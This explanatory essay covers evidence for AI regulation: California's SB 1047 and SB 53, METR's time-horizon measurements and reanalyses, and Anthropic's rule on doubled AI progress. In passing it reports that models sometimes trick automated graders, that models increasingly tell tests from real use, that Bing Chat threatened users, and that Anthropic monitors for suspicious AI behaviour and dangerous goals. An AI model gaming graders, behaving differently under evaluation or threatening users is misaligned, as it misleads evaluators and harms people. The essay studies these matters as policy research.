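Bommasani and colleagues relied mostly on AI companies' reports about their own models for evidence from the months since the veto. In February 2025, Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards to keep it from helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. In April, OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. In May,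 Anthropic added the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

These reports are better evidence for a safety law than a rising benchmark score, because the companies were testing for abilities connected to particular harms. However, the companies designed and marked the tests themselves, and "could not rule out" reflects the limits of a test as much as the abilities of a model. The reports also didn't settle the argument of the previous August. Bengio and colleagues had forecast that a year of progress would strengthen the case for regulation, and within ten months several companies were warning that their models were close to dangerous thresholds. But no model had caused mass casualties, so Lofgren could still have said that the harm was hypothetical.

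Bommasani and colleagues also cite three historical cases in which people could have acted on predictions before the damage was clear. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in private research while telling the public that the science was uncertain. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming accurately, but the company's public statements contradicted their forecasts. Computer scientists had warned about weak security on the early internet for years before 1988, when a student's runaway program infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day.

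Bommasani and colleagues chose three cases in which early warnings were right. The cases show that waiting for visible harm can have bad consequences, but estimating how often such warnings are right would also require looking at technologies that alarmed experts and then did little harm. The cases offer a stronger lesson about access to information, because the tobacco and oil companies held evidence that outsiders needed.

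That lesson shaped the recommendations of Bommasani and colleagues, who wanted developers to publish more about their safety practices and tests, and wanted the law to protect whistleblowers and independent researchers who examine models. They proposed a system for reporting harmful incidents after release, similar to those for other products. They also advised governments to update their thresholds, or replace the measure, as the technology changed. Under this approach, a first set of modest rules produces evidence that legislators use to write better ones. To judge the evidence, policymakers should ask about marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with a search engine or other older tools.

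SB 53 follows this plan closely by requiring published frameworks and incident reports. It keeps SB 1047's compute threshold but leaves out the liability for catastrophic damage.

Few people, if any, seem to have changed their minds between the two bills. Lofgren and Eshoo had already praised the public reporting and whistleblower provisions of SB 1047 while opposing the rest. Newsom had said in his veto message that he wanted safety protocols. He did accept a size threshold that he had criticised a year earlier, but a crude threshold matters less when crossing it mainly brings paperwork. The companies' warnings may have made the second bill more urgent. Still, its milder requirements seem to explain its success better than any new data on capabilities.

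### How much proof a rule needs

People who ask for evidence before regulation want different kinds of evidence. Lofgren wanted evidence of demonstrable harm. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in their book *AI Snake Oil* to putting a probability on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. They call such estimates meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can check a forecast of an AI catastrophe this way, because there is no series of similar cases.

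A capability trend meets neither standard, because it is not a harm and does not turn a guess about catastrophe into a calibrated probability. Under either standard, legislators have to disregard even a very steep trend.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a high standard of proof can prevent people from gathering the proof. Its first argument is that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and scoring a model on a benchmark is easier than tracing its effects on society. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

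Casper and colleagues also suspect some of the people who call for more evidence. They quote a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, a scientist who argued against climate action in 1990, and Lofgren and other members of Congress on AI, and invite readers to guess who said what. The striking resemblance between the quotes proves little, because an honest person would use much the same words when the evidence really was thin. Their point about conflicts of interest is more concrete. In 2024, Bommasani, Li and fifteen others published an essay arguing that policies involving a heavy commitment should require strong evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen, including Li, had industry ties that the essay did not disclose. Casper and Hadfield-Menell had also taken a side by signing the academics' letter for SB 1047.

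Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning certain uses. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them document tests or report incidents. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these cost little and produce the missing information.

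A calculation with invented numbers supports this. Suppose an AI-enabled disaster would cost $10 billion, and p is its probability if nobody acts. A reporting rule that costs $10 million and lowers the probability by a tenth is worth having if 0.1 × p × $10 billion is more than $10 million, so p must be above 1%. A ban that costs $1 billion and eliminates the danger is worth having only if p is above 10%. The cheaper rule is therefore justified at a lower probability of disaster, even though it is much less effective. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody knows whether p is 0.1% or 5%. But that objection applies equally to anyone who is sure the risk is negligible, and the reporting rule might help narrow the range.

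Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registering models, having outsiders assess their risks and reporting how much compute developers use. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. The United States had one, a government institute for AI safety, and partial proposals for two more. Casper and colleagues expect documentation to change behaviour as well as inform the public. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers because the records could later be used against them in court. If every developer had to keep such records, and courts could compare them, a careless company would stand out.

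They also consider the objection that reporting rules would lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. This answer somewhat underrates the drawbacks of reporting rules. Small firms find paperwork harder than large ones do, and a report can create a false impression of safety if nobody checks it. The two kinds of rule are also hard to separate. SB 1047, for example, combined testing and documentation with a duty to prevent harm.

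Five of the essay's seventeen signatories, including Bommasani and Li, later worked on the California report, which uses the same tobacco and oil examples as Casper and colleagues and recommends many of the same measures. The essay had already favoured incident reporting, so these signatories had not reversed their position. The two groups disagreed less than their dispute suggested, at least about rules meant to gather information.

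### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which capabilities improve quickly but evidence about the risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may impose rules that turn out to be unnecessary, ineffective or even harmful, and such rules can become entrenched. But waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprepared.

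Evidence remains scarce for several reasons. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in use, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Developers keep much of what they know to themselves, and outsiders cannot repeat the work because the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Waiting alone will therefore not resolve the dilemma, which strengthens the case for laws that make companies disclose what they know. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they report that several governments have begun to require such disclosure and that it is too early to know how useful it will be.

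Acting early and waiting for evidence both carry risks, but those risks are not always equal. A legislature can repeal a reporting requirement, though it may be slow to do so, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has released it for download. But a rule that keeps a useful medical system from patients also does irreversible harm, and that harm is harder to see. Trend data can help estimate how quickly the harm from waiting might grow, but they can't settle which error is worse.

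### What an 18-month delay means

If time horizons grow tenfold a year, as METR estimates, they double about every 3.6 months. In the 18 months between a legislature passing a rule and the rule taking effect, they would double 18 / 3.6 = 5 times, making them 2^5 = 32 times longer. If the best model could complete one-hour tasks half the time when legislators voted, the best model when the rule took effect could do the same with 32-hour tasks. At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, the increase would be about sixfold.

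Real delays can be longer. SB 53 took effect twenty-three months after SB 1047 was introduced, which is enough time for a roughly tenfold increase even at the slower rate.

But a 32-fold increase in a measured ability does not mean 32 times as much harm. The size of the increase depends on the scale, as Lewis's comparison of the two charts showed. Five doublings of the time horizon corresponded to only about 25 points on Epoch AI's capability index when it was launched, and neither scale measures harm.

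Harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack, whether they can get the materials, and how well the victims defend themselves. None of these has to grow with the AI's ability. Some quantities cannot grow 32-fold. If attackers already succeed in 10% of their attempts, better AI can raise their success rate tenfold at most. Companies may also add safeguards, as several did in 2025, and defenders can use the improved models too. The measured ability may also be the wrong one, since skill at long software tasks is weak evidence of skill in a laboratory.

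The error can also run in the other direction. An attack might require 20 hours of expert work that no would-be attacker can do. An AI system that improves from one-hour to ten-hour tasks may make little difference to the danger, while a further improvement to 32 hours may make the attack possible for the first time. The harm would then have risen from almost nothing to something serious, which is far more than the 32-fold increase in task length.

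The calculation does bear on how to write the rule. A law that prescribes a test chosen for current models may be obsolete before it takes effect. A duty to report on whichever model a company is about to release stays relevant for longer. Another option is an if-then commitment, which settles what a developer must do once a model reaches a given ability, before any model has reached it. This requires a test that reliably detects the ability, so Lofgren's complaint about missing tests still applies. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define their thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one.

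## METR's time-horizon chart

The growth rates in that calculation come from METR, which in March 2025 published a chart plotting the length of software tasks that leading models could complete against the models' release dates. The chart provided a measured growth rate for AI's abilities, which the letters about SB 1047 had lacked. The New York Times compared it to Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that the chart helped set off campaigning for a slowdown in AI development by people including Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. Bengio had backed SB 1047 seven months before the chart appeared, so it cannot have been what first worried him.

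Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI matters. The essay also complains that people who share the chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large part of the office workforce, though METR measures something much narrower.

### From a stopwatch to a trend line

METR first measures how long tasks take people. Its 228 tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from looking up a fact to work that takes about 30 hours. Each has clear instructions and a program that marks the result. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length (for times of one hour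 and four hours, this is two hours). For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate.

AI models then attempt the same tasks, six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff also look for runs in which the model tricked the marking program instead of doing the work, and re-mark them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

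The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, α reflects how strong the model is, and β sets how fast its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, a hypothetical model with α = 3 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes, has a time horizon of 2^5, or 32 minutes. It has a 77% chance of success on an 8-minute task and a 23% chance on a task of just over two hours. Its horizon for 80% success is six and a half minutes.

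Finally, METR plots each horizon on a logarithmic axis against the model's release date and fits a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not force the growth to be exponential.

A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take people two hours. When models succeed, they usually finish much faster than people do. Their chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so METR suggests picturing a new hire or a freelancer rather than an employee who has known the project for years.

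### Five hours, twelve hours, a working week

The 2025 chart showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, dropped 15, revised 53 and re-tested 14 models. The doubling time now depended heavily on where the fit began:

| Models released from | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Yearly growth, version 1.1 |
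|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth speeds up in recent years on both sets of tasks. The columns differ because the new tasks changed METR's estimates for the same models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 2019 figure is also the same in both versions, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models released before 2023.

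By this time METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check.

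METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks. According to The Information's account of the results, cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The chart changed at least one expert's forecast. Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR, predicted in mid-January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. In early March she wrote that this already felt much too conservative, because Opus 4.6's horizon was more than double that of a model released two and a half months earlier. She did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because its confidence interval was wide. A horizon of one working week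 (40 hours) in November would be at the upper end of her original range.

Her first forecast had relied on the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours. She had added only a few hours in case the recent speed-up was real, giving too little weight to the evidence she had seen for a faster rate.

### How long until a working month?

METR's paper used a working month, 167 hours, as a milestone. Reaching it from 16 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. Counting from May 2026, models would reach the milestone in 24 months (May 2028) if each doubling takes seven months, or in 12 months (May 2027) if each takes 3.6 months.

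Suppose a legislature decided in May 2026 that it wanted rules in force before AI could handle month-long projects. If it took 23 months, as California did, the rules would take effect in April 2028, a month early at the old rate of progress and eleven months late at the new one. Whether the rules arrived in time would depend only on which years are used to fit the trend line.

The starting point is uncertain as well. These are the waits, in months, for Mythos Preview's estimate and the two ends of its interval:

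| Horizon in May 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 30 | 15 |
| 16 hours | 24 | 12 |
| 55 hours | 11 | 6 |

Starting from the top of the interval, the trend would reach a working month sooner at the slow rate than it would from 16 hours at the fast rate. So for near milestones, the starting level matters about as much as the doubling time. For later milestones the doubling time matters more, because an error in it shifts the date further with each doubling, while an error in the starting level shifts every date by the same number of months. The two rates give dates one year apart for a working month and two years apart for a working year of about 2,000 hours.

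Even after six more months of progress, the latest reading alone does not settle which rate is right. From 16 hours in May, the old rate leads to 29 hours in November and the new rate to 51. A 40-hour working week falls between the two, and the uncertainty about each reading is larger than the 22-hour gap. The fitted doubling time is better evidence because it draws on many models, and it favours the new, faster rate.

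Whether that rate lasts depends on what caused it. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, attributes much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Companies had been raising their spending on this kind of training from a low base. The analysis argues that they can no longer increase it so quickly once it takes up a sizeable share of their compute, and that growth will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. The November figures don't show a slowdown yet, but the prediction also covers 2027. This argument is a much better reason to doubt that the fast rate will last than a general feeling that exponential growth must end, because readers can check it against companies' spending.

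It is also unclear what a month-long horizon would mean. In January 2026 METR published a list of the method's limits by Thomas Kwa, one of its main authors. Kwa notes that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months involve working with others. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or only one who gets none. There was no right answer as to which, because none of METR's tasks involved a conversation with a person. A law that refers to "month-long tasks" would therefore need to define them.

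### Wrong levels, right slope

Kwa stands by the growth rate and is not worried about errors in individual estimates. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, with an interval from under two hours to over 20 hours, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. Such errors often have little effect on the trend. For example, if METR's professionals were all twice as slow as the best engineers, every horizon would be double what it should be, and the whole line on a logarithmic chart would move up without changing slope.

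ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how far this holds. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, even if it comes from a few attempts or a guess. The reanalysis allowed those lengths to vary and counted the failed human attempts that METR leaves out. Errors in task length as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including failures raised them by 28–47%. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version.

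An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious, because it would change the slope of the trend line. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had human times for only five and estimated the rest. If those estimates are consistently too high, recent models look better than they are and the speed-up since 2024 is partly not real. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham raised this possibility inside METR. ErnestScribbler raises a related one, that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, but could not test it without data that METR has not published. The recent figures, which are the ones that matter for planning, depend more on the longest tasks, so they are less reliable than the seven-month figure, which rests on horizons from seconds to hours.

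### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so that going from three minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption when they reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the results how difficulty changes with length.

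A 30-minute task in METR's collection is not much harder for an AI than a two-minute one. The step from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the next tenfold step, from 30 minutes to five hours, even though the two look the same size on the chart. Outside the range of about 2 to 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the straight line that METR assumed.

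To check that their more flexible statistical models were not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian hid a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the hidden results from the rest. Their models did better than the standard method on all 12 ways of scoring the predictions. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest recent AI models, the old and new estimates are nearly the same.

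They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also computed an ability score for each model without using how long the tasks take humans. After rescaling, this score matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may work well as a chart of general skill at these tasks even where its minutes and hours are wrong. This fits Lewis's comparison of the chart with Epoch AI's index.

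The reanalysis casts more doubt on the extrapolation to a working month. When Nguyen and Fithian wrote, METR's longest tasks took about 30 hours, and they saw no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for longer tasks. If difficulty levels off again somewhere between a day and a month, horizons could rise quickly without much improvement in the underlying ability, while if it rises steeply, steady improvement could look like stagnation. The longer tasks in METR's November update may help show how difficulty changes over that range, provided enough people have actually done them.

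*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and found it useful for ranking models and following their progress. The paper treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, and the curve as a convenient shape that isn't based on a theory of how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems. Without such a theory, the curve provides little evidence about tasks longer than those in the data.

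### Other kinds of work

METR has also applied the method outside software. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models processed images poorly. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR found similar exponential trends across the domains it studied, which gives some support for generalising the growth rate but none for generalising the horizon lengths.

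The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is arbitrary and doesn't measure reliability. Kwa largely agrees. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and to measure a 99% horizon METR would need about 300 varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones. METR replies that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This is evidence about how fast models are improving, but the shorter 80% horizon is more relevant to Marcus's question of whether anyone can rely on them today.

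In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examines how much shorter time horizons might be in practice by comparing projections from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. METR had not published readings for all the models involved, so Naam used estimates based on Epoch AI's capability index. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's for the same models. When Naam instead used the projected frontier for September 2026, 26.7 hours, the gaps grew to 133 and 177 times. These ratios imply that the companies' own figures were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

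The smaller ratios are the fairer comparison because they don't compare one company's model with another's. Even so, the conversion between scales can't by itself explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. The gap resembles those METR found between domains, and research inside a company is very different from a well-defined task that is scored automatically. Naam also found that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections. This is a greater challenge to the chart because, if the slower growth continued, the chart's growth rate would not apply to real work either. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish that.

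For its November update, METR directly tested the difference between tidy and untidy work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

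Reinforcement learning is a likely explanation. It works best where a computer can grade the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics, and there is no quick way to grade the choice of a research question. METR's original tasks were all graded automatically, so they came from the kind of work in which this training helps most. Kwa admits that METR can't easily avoid this, because any task a program can grade can also be used for training.

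AI risk depends a lot on how much weak judgement limits the usefulness of a model's other abilities. A model that can write a week's worth of code but cannot choose what to build still needs a person to direct it, though that person might direct many such models at once. A time horizon therefore cannot show how much AI speeds up AI research. METR tried to estimate this more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

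### Developers with and without AI

METR's own productivity experiments show that time horizons can be only loosely connected to usefulness. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

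The best models of the time had horizons of about an hour but did not help these programmers, who knew their own projects far better than METR's timed professionals knew the test tasks. Their code also had to meet the projects' standards for style and documentation, not just pass automatic scoring.

An example with invented numbers shows how using a capable model can waste time. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand. Instructing the AI and waiting for it takes 20 minutes, checking its work takes an hour, and half the time the result is useless and the programmer has to do the task by hand. The average is 20 + 60 + 0.5 × 120 = 140 minutes, 17% longer than working alone. If the success rate rises to 80%, the average falls to 104 minutes, 13% less than working alone. At the original 50% success rate, halving the checking time would cut the average to 110 minutes. Kwa likewise says that converting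 a time horizon into a speed-up requires measuring how long people spend on prompting, waiting, checking and repairing.

METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers returning from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited programmers were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include no effect, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which affected the results. Some declined to join, and 30–50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thought the true speed-up was likely to be larger than its estimates.

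The trials suggest that AI went from slowing these programmers down to speeding them up within about a year. They don't show by how much, and they certainly don't show a gain in proportion to the time horizon, which grew several-fold over the same period. METR has since looked for other methods, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave of their work. This method doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it lacks the random assignment that made the first trial convincing. It also relies on someone's estimate of how long each task would have taken without AI, which the programmers in the first trial judged badly.

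### Trends in government reports

Official bodies have used such trends more cautiously than campaigners have. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report found that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete unaided, measured by how long an expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. It also reported that models succeeded on about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024, and completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

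The institute ran its own tests, so its estimate of an eight-month doubling time is useful support for METR's estimate of seven months. It also predates most of the evidence for a faster rate. Officials who planned around the published figure would have expected cyber horizons to grow a little under threefold in the following year. If cyber horizons had grown as quickly as METR's software horizons, the increase would have been tenfold. The report leaves open how success in a test environment carries over to attacks on real networks, where defenders notice intruders and respond.

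In early 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a paper on possible AI trajectories to 2030. It describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates. In the first, AI in 2030 is not much better than today's, and in the last it matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The paper treats all four as plausible. That is a reasonable reading of the data, which come mostly from software and fit a doubling time of either seven months or 3.6 months, depending on the years included. But the paper gives a finance ministry no guide to how much money to set aside for each scenario.

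Britain's Government Office for Science first set out its scenarios for AI in 2030 in 2023, before METR's chart existed, and based little of them on measured trends. The scenarios combine assumptions about AI's abilities with assumptions about who controls the systems, how safe they are, how widely people use them and how well countries cooperate. The office did not offer them as predictions. Of the five scenarios, one describes AI that disappoints its investors, another describes AI that disrupts the workforce, and a third, "Wild West", describes criminals and hostile states misusing many moderately capable systems. The harm in "Wild West" comes from the spread of these systems and weak control over them, so a government worried about that future would need better policing and fraud prevention even if time horizons stopped growing.

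## Anthropic's rule on doubled AI progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, whose latest version took effect on 8 July. It includes a threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused by AI that does AI research. Unlike the compute thresholds in American and European law, which apply once a model is large enough, this threshold depends on the slope of a trend. Anthropic declared in November that it had been met.

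The rule reflects a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help even more. Anthropic writes that if this happened, all the other threats in the policy, including help with biological weapons, could develop very quickly.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic would reach the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It would also reach it through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has these conditions:

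- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general gains in productivity.
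- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

The rate of progress has doubled when one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. CFG's growth rates are about 4.5-fold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms, which give a 13.5-fold gain in an ordinary year and about a 182-fold gain in a year at the doubled rate.

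Under the rule, progress has to be twice as fast as in the fastest earlier period, but AI only has to be a plausible explanation for much of the difference. The weak causal requirement suits an early warning, since proving the cause could take years. It also means that a declaration by Anthropic would not prove that AI caused the doubling.

Anthropic has found the threshold hard to define. It added a first version in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, and changed it again in February, April and July 2026. The July revision addressed the case where AI tools make research far faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stays steady because other sources of improvement are declining. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because there would be no strong reason to expect acceleration. That is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway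 progress, but a company in that position would still depend on AI for much of its research and would face many of the same problems in overseeing it.

### What Anthropic has to do

Until February 2026, the policy, as Semafor summarised it, required Anthropic to stop training if AI reached a certain threshold, unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe. One executive explained to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

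The rewritten policy contains no automatic pause. Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything";
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings and partly by testing its own auditing methods;
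- become better at finding ways around its models' safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes together;
- publish risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent outside expert.

Some of this work began well before the threshold. Anthropic announced in April that it had launched the planned security projects.

The policy lists more demanding recommendations for the whole industry in a separate column. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's models. The argument should also cover malicious employees, up to the chief executive, and the possibility that training has given the models dangerous goals. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard unilaterally.

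Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have a comparable model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither situation is likely while several companies are closely matched and know little about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to its managers at the time.

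So the threshold mostly triggers security work, monitoring and disclosure. A false alarm would therefore do little harm, and Anthropic has less reason to avoid declaring the threshold met than it would under the old pledge.

### The risk reports of February and August

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR published a review of that part of the report, agreeing with the conclusion but finding the evidence inadequate.

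Much of METR's criticism concerned Anthropic's survey of how its employees used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also knew from its 2025 trial with programmers how badly people judge AI's effect on their own work. It still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

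METR's more basic objection was that the report considered whether AI could fully automate research but neglected the chance that AI might speed research up substantially long before that. METR recommended that Anthropic report leading indicators, which change before the finished models do. These would give more warning than benchmark scores, because a model's scores reflect research its developers did months earlier.

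The next risk report, published in August, covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. That version's central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

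The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. If a central estimate is just under a threshold, the true value has nearly an even chance of being over it, or somewhat less if the estimate tends to run high. Readers of the private version could have worked this out, but the public version disclosed only that the estimate was below the threshold, which is little help for an early warning.

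According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic also said in the August report that it was fairly confident something other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025, but that it thought AI had since become a key factor in keeping progress fast.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to its unreleased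 models.

Their main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. They compared its slope since October 2025 with its slope from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
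| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

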